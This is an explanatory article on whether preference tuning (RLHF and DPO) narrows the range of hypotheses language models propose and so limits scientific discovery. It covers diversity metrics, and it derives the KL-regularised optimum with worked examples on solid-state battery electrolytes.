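# Does preference tuning narrow the hypotheses AI models propose, and does that harm scientific discovery?

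## The argument, and the training steps it refers to

Large language models learn from large amounts of text to continue or answer a piece of writing, and scientists now ask them for hypotheses as well as summaries and code. Before releasing a model, its developer usually trains it further to give answers people like. Some researchers suspect that this further training narrows the range of ideas a model offers, and that a scientific community that relies on such models will miss discoveries it would otherwise have made.

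Solid-state batteries use a solid electrolyte instead of a liquid one to carry ions between the electrodes. Chemists are still looking for a solid that conducts lithium ions well, stays stable and can be mass-produced. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worry that if fifty laboratories each asked a language model what to try next, all of them would hear the same few names: LLZO, a garnet-type oxide of lithium, lanthanum and zirconium, and NASICON, another long-studied family of ceramics. Money and laboratory time would then go to materials that already have a large literature. Bisht and colleagues did not test which electrolytes models recommend, though they did run an experiment with twelve models on hypotheses about other published work.

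Even without preference tuning, a model would mention LLZO and NASICON often, because they dominate the literature it learns from. Bisht and colleagues argue that training on human judgments strengthens this tendency towards familiar materials, because the scientists who judge the outputs have read the same papers.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is the result of pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a neural network to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, over trillions of tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which released the data and intermediate versions for every stage of a model family, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the first stage alone. A base model continues a text in the manner it began, which isn't always helpful. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as an exam paper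 would. The boundary between pretraining and later training is blurry, since Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and worked reasoning into a late stage of pretraining to prepare the model for the training that followed.

Everything after pretraining is post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns by predicting tokens, but the text now consists of example answers for it to imitate. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, whose recipe later developers copied and extended. They hired 40 contractors to write and judge answers, and their fine-tuning set covered about 13,000 prompts. Nowadays the examples often come from other models. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million examples that two other models had written, according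 to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on comparisons between answers instead of example answers. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank several answers to the same prompt, then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The language model then answered further prompts, the reward model scored those answers, and the training algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with high scores. Most developers add a KL penalty, which penalises the model for differing from a reference model, normally the same model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate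 only for answers like those it learned from, and because a model trained without the penalty could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Loss of variety was therefore already a known hazard of the method. How much the penalty protects against it depends on the mathematics of the training objective.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model was tuned to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

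Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The reference model stays in the formula, so the model is still penalised for departing from it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classes RLHF and DPO together as preference fine-tuning, and "preference tuning" here means either of them. The preferences don't have to come from humans. Karouzos and colleagues note that a GPT model judged some of the pairs for the conversational version of Olmo 3.

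Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not use preferences. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3* and applied it last, after SFT and DPO. The model earns a reward only when a program confirms that it has solved a mathematics problem correctly or followed a checkable instruction, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the reward as a function that returns 1 or 0. No such quick function exists for deciding which electrolyte to try. Bisht and colleagues point out that a simulation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, and an attempt to make the material can take months.

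The smallest Tülu 3 model's scores give an idea of how much each training step helps. On AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with a rival's, it won 12.4 per cent of comparisons after SFT, 33.5 per cent after DPO and 34.5 per cent after training with verifiable rewards. Its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 76.2 to 84.3 to 87.6 per cent over the same steps. Nearly all of the AlpacaEval gain came from DPO, the preference step, so developers are unlikely to drop it.

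The order of the training steps varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages for Apertus 1.5, an open model whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO and added a final alignment stage. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant of Olmo 3, called RL-Zero, by applying verifiable rewards directly to the base model. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant therefore measures the combined effect of several steps, and cannot by itself show that preference tuning caused a loss of variety.

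### A distribution of answers

At each point in a reply, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one. Asking the same question ten times may produce ten somewhat different replies. So "the hypotheses a model proposes" means a probability distribution over answers, and each reply is one sample from it.

Rafailov and colleagues give an example of why someone would want to reshape this distribution. Suppose half of all people believe some misconception. A model should be able to report that the misconception is common, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers on the subject. When a question has a known answer, the goal is to concentrate probability on that answer, but for an open question, such as which electrolyte will work, nobody can say beforehand where to concentrate it.

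Suppose, as an invented example, that a model names a neglected material in 5 per cent of its replies before preference tuning and in 0.5 per cent afterwards. If fifty laboratories each ask once, the chance that at least one hears of the material falls from 92 per cent to 22 per cent. No single laboratory would notice the change, because it would most likely have heard a different suggestion in either case. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, similarly argues that the problem persists because tuning visibly improves the default answer, while the lost variety shows up only across a large body of outputs.

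### The five premises

Getting from a training method to missed discoveries takes five premises.

1. Preference tuning narrows what a model says. The comparison is with the same model just before that step. Its replies to a given question spread less widely afterwards.
2. The narrowing reaches the substance of hypotheses and removes some worth testing. If a model phrased everything alike but still named twenty materials, science would lose nothing. Nor would it lose much if the model stopped naming materials that known chemistry rules out. Some of the missing proposals have to be worth a laboratory's time.
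3. Models and users share the narrowing, so the community's range shrinks. If every developer's model had its own favourite material, fifty laboratories with different models could still cover the field between them. Bisht and colleagues expect the favourites to coincide, because the people who judge answers draw on one scientific consensus, and because developers train some models on the outputs of others, which can pass a bias along.
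4. Communities with a smaller range discover less, even when the lost proposals would mostly have been wrong. Most neglected electrolytes will presumably fail. The claim is that a field where somebody tries them anyway does better in the long run than a field where everybody works on the likeliest candidate.
5. Nothing else makes up the loss. Scientists might recover the missing ideas from a stronger model, from several models that criticise one another, or from their own heads. Bisht and colleagues reply that a critic can only choose among proposals a model has already produced, and that a larger model with the same training will probably arrive at the same place more fluently. They grant that human scientists are biased too. But a scientist who is wrong faces replication attempts and hostile colleagues, and they doubt that consulting more AI systems applies the same pressure.

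If all five premises hold, a scientific community that takes its hypotheses from preference-tuned models discovers less than it could. But evidence for one premise gives little support to the next. For example, a precise measurement of how much tuning narrows short stories wouldn't show whether it narrows hypotheses about electrolytes, let alone how it affects what a community of chemists discovers.

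Bisht and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. In a position paper on AI systems that would carry out research with no human in charge, they name preference tuning as one of four obstacles. The others are a drift towards problems that are easy to measure, training text that lacks failed experiments and unwritten laboratory know-how, and benchmarks that reward single predictions over long investigations. They limit their case to the natural sciences because in mathematics a proof checker can expose a wrong idea within seconds. They object to the models working autonomously, but recommend them as collaborators for human scientists.

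The worry about communities is older. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) fear scientific monocultures, in which one approach to producing knowledge crowds out the alternatives. The term comes from farming, where growing a single crop is efficient but leaves the field vulnerable to pests. A monoculture of knowing develops when researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools. Similarly, when online studies caught on in social science, self-report questionnaires, which are easy to put online, became more common than measures of behaviour. A monoculture of knowers develops when AI tools, which reflect the standpoint of their training data and developers, replace people with different backgrounds and training.

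Messeri and Crockett also explain why scientists might not foresee this. In what they call the illusion of exploratory breadth, researchers believe they are exploring all testable hypotheses when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. In *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, a Scientific American interview with both of them, Crockett added that when many fields build on one model, an error in it can affect all of them. Their concern covers AI tools in general, including those that predict protein structures, and would apply even if no developer had ever used preference tuning. It is relevant to premises 3 and 4, about what a community shares and what it loses, but hardly to premise 1.

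Karouzos and colleagues question premise 1 as stated, because in their measurements the loss of variety depends on the training data and often appears as early as supervised fine-tuning. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives grounds to doubt premise 2, because it found that preference-tuned models produce more variety among answers that meet a quality standard. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) qualifies premises 4 and 5. In its simulations, the harm depends on the structure of the problem, and advice that fits each team's situation can restore diversity. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) also challenges premise 5, with a modified form of preference tuning that yields more varied answers at higher quality.

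## What counts as diversity among hypotheses, and how it is measured

Karouzos et al. and Shypula et al. can both be right about how post-training affects variety, because they measured different kinds of variety. A set of hypotheses can vary in wording, meaning, the type of research proposed, or the viewpoint behind it.

Hypotheses can differ in wording, meaning, type or viewpoint. "Aluminium makes LLZO conduct better" and "LLZO's conductivity rises when it contains aluminium" differ only in wording. Replacing aluminium with gallium changes the meaning, because a chemist would have to make a different material to test the claim. But twenty proposals to add twenty different elements are still of one type. Proposals of other types might be to explain why ions move quickly through the crystal, to measure how much the shape of a sample distorts published conductivities, or to test a predicted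 null result, such as that a popular additive makes no difference. All of these could still come from a single viewpoint, for instance that solid-state batteries are held back by poor conductivity rather than by the difficulty of mass production.

Diversity of wording can rise while diversity of meaning falls. Karouzos and colleagues measured both in stories written by the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Over post-training, an index of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the spread of meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They also warn that a model can keep a wide statistical spread of answers and still lose whole viewpoints.

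### When a question has several valid answers

Variety is useful only when a question has more than one valid answer. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) sort questions by whether they are fully specified and whether the set of valid answers is finite. A request for the Nobel Prize winners of 2025 is fully specified and has a short, finite list of answers. A request for a proof that there are infinitely many primes is also fully specified, but mathematicians know at least 200 proofs. "Which continent is the most diverse?" has few possible answers but is not fully specified, because the asker hasn't defined "diverse".

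Kirsten and colleagues define coverage as the share of valid answers that a model gives, and call it narrow when it falls below a threshold that depends on the purpose. When nobody can list every valid answer, they group answers into classes, such as proof strategies, and count the classes.

The question "Which electrolyte should we try next?" is underspecified, since the asker may care about cost, stability or conductivity. It's also unclear what makes an answer valid. If a valid answer is a material that will work, there may be only a handful, and nobody knows which they are. If it is a material worth testing, there are many more, but chemists will disagree about which ones qualify. Kirsten and colleagues let an outside judge decide what counts as valid. To test whether models name a wide range of physicists, they could use Wikipedia's list of physicists as a stand-in for the full set.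 No such list exists for untested hypotheses, so researchers usually measure how much the hypotheses in a set differ from one another.

### One model, several models, a whole community

Diversity can be measured across repeated answers from one model, answers from several models, or the ideas that a whole community pursues. It can rise within each laboratory while falling across the field. Suppose that ten laboratories each consider only one electrolyte, and each a different one. All ten then adopt the same model, which suggests any of four electrolytes with equal probability. Each laboratory now considers four electrolytes instead of one, but the field considers four instead of ten.

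Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas per session. They measured variety between sessions from the first idea in each, and variety within a session from how quickly its ideas reached new categories. Giving each session a different persona, such as a retired politician, raised the number of categories among ten first ideas from 8.7 to 14.1, close to the human figure of 14.3. But the personas also made ideas within each session reach new categories more slowly.

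A single model's measured diversity also depends on how people prompt it. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish accessible diversity, the variety that appears under ordinary prompting, from latent diversity, the variety they can extract by asking repeatedly and forbidding every earlier answer. A model with low accessible and high latent diversity can still produce the alternatives, but a scientist who asks once won't see them.

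Even for a community, pooled answers can hide whether each member's choices vary or the members consistently differ from one another. For example, ten chemists in one town might each toss a coin every morning to choose between garnets and sulphides, while in another town five chemists always work on garnets and five always on sulphides. A survey on a single day would find about the same split in both towns, so the surveyor would have to ask each chemist again on another day to tell the towns apart.

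Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, did this with simulated people. In one version they gave a model 150 different contexts, such as descriptions of people with various jobs and home towns, and in each context asked it twice which colour it associated with a word. They repeated this for 199 words. Internal variation is the perceptual difference between one simulated person's two colours. Population variation is the average difference between the colours that different people chose. When the two are equal, everyone is in effect drawing from the same distribution, like the coin-tossing chemists. The score for a word is the average gap between them over S simulated people:

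d = (1/S) · Σ |internal − population| / √2

Dividing the gap by √2 gives a point's distance from the diagonal on a graph of one quantity against the other. Human participants averaged 15.82, which none of the ten models reached. However, a high score doesn't guarantee thoughtful disagreement. Murthy and colleagues report in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025) that unrelated or scrambled text in the prompt increased diversity more than personas did.

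Fifty laboratories that all sample from one model are like the coin-tossers. Their proposals may differ on a given day, but none has a lasting reason to pursue something the others don't.

### The formulas

For variety of meaning, researchers usually start from embeddings. An embedding model, or encoder, turns a text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For K texts with embeddings e₁ to eₖ, the mean pairwise cosine distance is

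D = 1 − 2/(K(K − 1)) · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where the sum runs once over every pair.

Normalised entropy suits variety of type. Somebody first has to draw up a list of types and sort the hypotheses into them. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, used seven kinds of gap that can motivate a study, such as a contradiction or a missing explanation, and seven kinds of method, such as formal derivation or the synthesis of existing approaches. If A is the set of categories and p(c) is the share of ideas in category c, then

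H = −(1/log |A|) · Σ p(c) log p(c)

H is 0 when every idea falls into one category and 1 when all categories are equally common. Ideas that split evenly between two of the seven categories score log 2 / log 7, or about 0.36. H does not depend on which categories the ideas fall into, so a model that only synthesises and a community that only derives would both score 0. Chen and colleagues therefore also report total variation distance, the share of a model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human distribution.

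These numbers depend on how accurate the sorting was. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini for the sorting, although it was also one of the models under study. It agreed closely with two of them on a sample of 150 papers, but they had used those papers to refine the categories. Neither list has a category for null results, so a shortage of them could not lower the score.

The Vendi score gives an effective number of distinct items. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where a forest with ten species has an effective number well below ten if nearly all its trees belong to one of them. The calculation starts from a square table K of the similarities between all n items, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing K by n gives a table whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ add up to 1, so they can play the part that the shares of each species play in ecology. The score is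 the exponential of their entropy:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Take three hypotheses, of which the first two are identical and the third is unrelated to them. The table K is

```
1  1  0
1  1  0
0  0  1
```

Multiplying K by the vector (1, 1, 0) gives (2, 2, 0), so 2 is an eigenvalue of K. Multiplying K by (0, 0, 1) leaves the vector unchanged, so 1 is another eigenvalue, and the third is 0. Dividing the eigenvalues by three gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The entropy is −(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3), or about 0.637, and its exponential is about 1.89. This score is slightly below 2, the number of distinct hypotheses in the set, because one of them appears twice and the other only once.

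With nine identical hypotheses and one unrelated one, the score drops to 1.38. This is a problem for anyone worried about neglected ideas, because the one unusual proposal adds little to the score. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers a family of scores that differ in their sensitivity to rare items. The ordinary score has order 1. The same ten hypotheses score 1.6 at order 0.5, which is more sensitive to rare items.

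The Vendi score's main advantage over average distance is that it keeps growing as ideas are added. If a large set divides evenly into two unrelated groups, then four, then eight, the average distance goes from about 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.88, while the Vendi score goes from 2 to 4 to 8. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the two measures can be expected to agree when they use the same embeddings, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

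A Vendi score should also be compared with a realistic maximum. Ten hypotheses could in theory score 10, but scientific texts always resemble one another somewhat. Bisht and colleagues scored sets of ten hypotheses about ten different papers and got 6.5 for materials science and 7.4 for biology. They got 2.9 for ten hypotheses from one model about one materials paper, which is low, but less extreme when compared with 6.5 than with 10.

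### Counting only the good answers

A model that stops making errors also looks less diverse. Suppose it answers a mathematics problem ten times. Six answers are correct and use three different methods, while the other four are each wrong in a different way. After training, all ten answers are correct and the same three methods appear. The number of distinct answers has dropped from seven to three, but only the wrong ones have disappeared.

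Quality-filtered diversity is the diversity among outputs that pass a quality test. Karouzos and colleagues calculate mean pairwise distance over all of a model's outputs and again over only the correct ones. A drop in the first figure alone during training means the model is making fewer errors, while a drop in both means its correct answers have become more alike.

Shypula and colleagues filter differently, measuring "effective semantic diversity", the number of distinct valid outputs divided by the number of attempts. A computer program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something, and two programs are the same if they return the same results on every input. Suppose a base model writes ten programs, of which two run and do different things, and a tuned model writes ten, of which nine run and do four different things. The base model is more varied among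 working programs, since no two are alike, but filtering this way reverses the ranking because the tuned model produces four distinct working programs in ten attempts and the base model only two.

Which figure matters more depends on how hard it is to sort good answers from bad. Someone who can test a million programs overnight can accept a low success rate in exchange for variety, but a chemist who needs months to test one material cannot, so counting per attempt suits the chemist better. But the chemist also has no quick test of validity, so somebody has to judge which hypotheses are good enough to count, and may reject the unfamiliar ones.

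### Paraphrases, nonsense and negations

Ten paraphrases of one idea should count as one idea, but embeddings come close to that only if the paraphrases also share a style. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 for two long sentences that differ by two words. Ten texts that were all this similar to each other would have a Vendi score of about 1.3. But Deng and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.37 between two people's suggestions to eat more fruit. Ten texts with that similarity would score 6.9, more than Bisht and colleagues' ten hypotheses about ten different materials papers scored.

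This matters for comparisons with humans, because models tend to phrase different ideas alike, while people phrase even the same idea in many ways. In Deng and colleagues' study, a model described a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope so similarly that the two ideas had an embedding similarity of 0.71. When the researchers measured diversity by categories of meaning instead, people's ideas were still more diverse than the default model's, but the standardised gap was only a third to a half as large. Embeddings alone therefore probably overstate the gap between humans and models.

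Ten absurd, unrelated ideas would score high on distance and on the Vendi score unless a quality filter removed them. Shypula and colleagues note that random tokens are maximally diverse. In their tests, a base model looked the most varied on embeddings, but hardly any of its programs ran. Friedman and Dieng say that their Vendi score needs a separate measure of quality alongside it.

A hypothesis and its negation pose the opposite problem, because they are rival claims in nearly the same words. Take "this additive raises conductivity" and "this additive does not raise conductivity". A field is better placed to find out which is true if some people believe each than if everybody believes the first. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, however, negating one of the two long sentences raised their similarity to 0.98. A pair that close has a Vendi score of 1.06. *Semantic Adapter for Universal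 Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose encoders do not place a headline clearly closer to its paraphrase than to its negation, and *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found that reference answers to bioinformatics questions stayed highly similar to their negations. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tries to fix this by further training encoders on examples of negation and hedging.

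Karouzos and colleagues add a measure that does respond to negation. A classifier estimates whether each output entails or contradicts another, and the score is near 0 for outputs that imply one another, near 1 for unrelated ones and above 1 for contradictory ones. A score above 1 is ambiguous, because a model that contradicts itself may be representing two real positions or may just be incoherent.

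None of these scores is evidence that a hypothesis is true, testable or new. An embedding score compares the members of a set only with one another, so ten familiar ideas from ten different areas of a field can score higher than nine familiar ideas and one that would have changed the field. The distance between two texts also doesn't measure how much their theories differ. Bisht and colleagues recall that in 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers held to be impossible, and that he received a Nobel Prize for it 29 years later. A sentence proposing five-fold symmetry differs by one word from a sentence proposing the accepted six-fold symmetry, so an encoder would probably have placed them close together. A quality filter based on expert opinion in 1982 would have rejected the five-fold hypothesis.

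## Why preference tuning concentrates probability

In preference tuning, judgments like those of the crystallographers in 1982 help determine how often a model proposes a hypothesis. When the training objective includes a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the optimal probabilities for that objective.

### The optimum

Take a single question. Let π(y) be the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it, and r(y) its reward. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

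J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, which is 0 when the two agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how much the divergence costs. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)])

The values in square brackets don't add up to 1, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into one:

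π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J(π) is then β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof. The formula for π\* is older, and Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on it.

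Suppose a reference model proposes a garnet electrolyte with probability 0.5, a NASICON ceramic with probability 0.3 and a neglected material with probability 0.2. The reward model scores them 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. With β = 0.1, the factors exp(r/β) are about 22,026, 2,981 and 148. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 11,013, 894 and 30, and dividing by the total gives the tuned model's probabilities of 0.923, 0.075 and 0.002. The effective number of hypotheses (the exponential of the entropy) falls from 2.80 to 1.33.

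| | Garnet | NASICON | Neglected material | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 2.80 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.577 | 0.283 | 0.140 | 2.59 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 0.075 | 0.002 | 1.33 |
| Optimum, β = 0.01 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 1.00 |

A larger β therefore narrows the output distribution less. But the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

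The penalty, which Rafailov and colleagues expected to preserve variety, does so only weakly in this example. At β = 0.1, the optimum scores J = 0.939, a model that always named the garnet would score 0.931, and the untouched reference model would score 0.84. Complete collapse scores only 0.008 below the optimum, so a training run that overshoots the optimum barely lowers its score.

Under the same formula, every answer that the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents as a guarantee against collapse. But that probability can still be too small for the answer to appear when a laboratory asks once, or even a hundred times. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that if two answers start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 in reward, the better-scoring one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other when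 β is 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used.

### How a small majority becomes a large one

In the usual recipe, the differences in reward come from how often raters disagree. Reward models normally assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ is

P(y over y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

If a share p of the raters prefer y, the best-fitting rewards differ by log(p/(1 − p)). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put this difference into the formula for the optimum and found that, with two answers,

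π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and 60 per cent of raters prefer the first, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, optimal tuning raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the tuned model gives the first answer 98 per cent of the time. In Slocum and colleagues' example, an 80 per cent majority becomes 99.9999 per cent. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1.

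Raising to the tenth power is like polling ten raters at random, discarding the poll unless all ten agree, and otherwise giving their answer. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer, 98 per cent of the unanimous polls produce that answer. At β = 0.01, the poll would need a hundred unanimous raters.

Slocum and colleagues describe a hard geometry problem for which 60 per cent of the preferred solutions use synthetic geometry and 40 per cent use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a tuned model may keep trying synthetic geometry and failing. If it used synthetic geometry 98 per cent of the time, the figure from the example above, fifty attempts would have only a 58 per cent chance of including one with coordinates. If it used coordinates 40 per cent of the time, as in the preferred solutions, fifty attempts would almost certainly include one.

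With more than two answers, the winner doesn't need a majority. Slocum and colleagues extend their result to this case by assuming the Plackett–Luce model, the many-answer version of Bradley–Terry. Here p is the share of people who like an answer best. Imagine ten electrolytes that a reference model names equally often. One is the first choice of 15 per cent of chemists, and the other nine split the remaining 85 per cent evenly. At β = 0.1, the optimal model names the first material 92 per cent of the time. The extension requires preferences to be consistent, because no set of rewards fits if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

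Amplifying the majority view is sometimes right. Slocum and colleagues mention that raters disagreed on 37 per cent of the comparisons in the dataset they trained on, and that much of this was probably random error. Giving the majority more weight removes such error. Amplification also suits questions with a known answer, but it is harder to defend for untested electrolytes, because the minority may have a good reason to disagree.

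Researchers disagree about which part of the objective concentrates probability. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the maximisation of average reward, which the penalty opposes. The second account seems better, because without any penalty the model would do best by always giving the top-scoring answer, even if only 51 per cent of raters preferred it. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty combines two terms, one that rewards the model's own entropy and one that rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. Because β weights both, a developer who lowers it to let the model improve also lowers the reward for variety. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, weights the two terms separately.

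Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point to the reference model instead. They show that the optimum reproduces the raters' split exactly if β is 1 and the reference model gives all the answers equally often. Real reference models are far less even. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one of the two almost all the probability, perhaps because the answers differed in length and longer texts are less probable. With such an uneven reference model, the raters' opinion may hardly matter, even if the reward model represents it perfectly. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. A minority view can therefore disappear because most raters dislike it or because the reference model rarely expressed it.

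### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters favor typical answers, so their preferences reinforce the reference model's habits. The paper draws on psychological research which found that people tend to like what they have encountered often, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. It calls the resulting skew in preference data "typicality bias".

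They measure how typical an answer is by its log probability under the reference model, and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which is the same for every answer to a question and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

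When answers are equally good, the last factor doesn't affect their relative probabilities, so the optimum is the reference distribution raised to a power above 1 and rescaled. This shifts probability toward the answers that were already most likely. For example, squaring and rescaling the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The bias acts as a tie-breaker, so it matters most for questions with many good answers.

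To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. In these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. As an answer's relative probability rose from one standard deviation below the mean to one above it, its chance of being rated the more helpful of the pair rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting statistically for correctness, they estimated α at between 0.46 and 0.49.

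This is decent evidence that the bias exists, but not that it is large enough to collapse a model. The formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, but the appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* shows that the regression used the average log probability per token. For answers of 100 tokens, the whole-answer figure is 100 times the average, so the matching α is 0.0057 rather than 0.57. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, and familiarity alone raises the garnet's share from 50 to 51 per cent. Using 0.57 directly would give an exponent of 6.7 and a share of 97 per cent. The regression also used base models, whereas the penalty is usually measured against the model after supervised fine-tuning.

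Another problem is that equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer or more complete answer might be both more probable and more helpful. A base model may also assign a text high probability because its phrasing is conventional, even if the idea is strange. So a rater who prefers smooth prose isn't necessarily rejecting strange ideas, such as using a neglected electrolyte.

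The same appendix reports a wider but cruder check on four preference datasets. Five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. GPT-4 supplied the judgments for one of the datasets, so replacing human raters with a model doesn't obviously remove the pattern. But the check didn't control for answer quality, so a base model that recognised good answers would also beat chance.

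### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which one comes first. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, which averages over the tuned model's answers, while the forward KL averages over the reference model's answers. Textbooks illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two humps. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one hump, while minimising the forward KL stretches it across both. Many researchers inferred that the reverse penalty makes tuned models lose variety and that a forward penalty would preserve it.

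GX-Chen and colleagues find two mistakes in this inference. First, the textbook result depends on fitting a curve that can have only one peak. When they fitted a flexible distribution, both directions reproduced both peaks. Second, the penalty measures distance from the reference model, but the target of training is π\*, so if π\* has one peak, a perfect fit to it has one too.

A forward penalty has a different optimum,

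π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the electrolyte example with β = 0.1, this formula gives 0.848, 0.116 and 0.036. The effective number is 1.66, which is better than 1.33 but still far below the reference model's 2.80. So the direction of the penalty has some effect in this example, though switching it doesn't come close to keeping the original variety. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that replacing the KL with other divergences of the same general family leaves their bias in place.

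GX-Chen and colleagues explain concentration by comparing two answers at a time. Under the usual reverse penalty,

log(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

Unless the difference in reward offsets the difference in reference probability, one answer gets more probability than the other, and with a small β it gets far more. In one of their simulations, the likelier of two good answers had a reward of 0.75 and the less likely one a reward of 1.0. The equation predicts equal probabilities at β ≈ 0.132. As predicted, the simulated optimum favoured the likelier answer at β = 0.15 and the less likely one at β = 0.10.

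They also used the equation in reverse to work out which rewards would make every answer above a quality threshold equally likely. Training on those adjusted rewards kept more variety in several tests. In a model that designs drug molecules, it slightly increased the average number of distinct high-scoring molecules, although broader measures of chemical variety hardly changed.

### The route DPO takes

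Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

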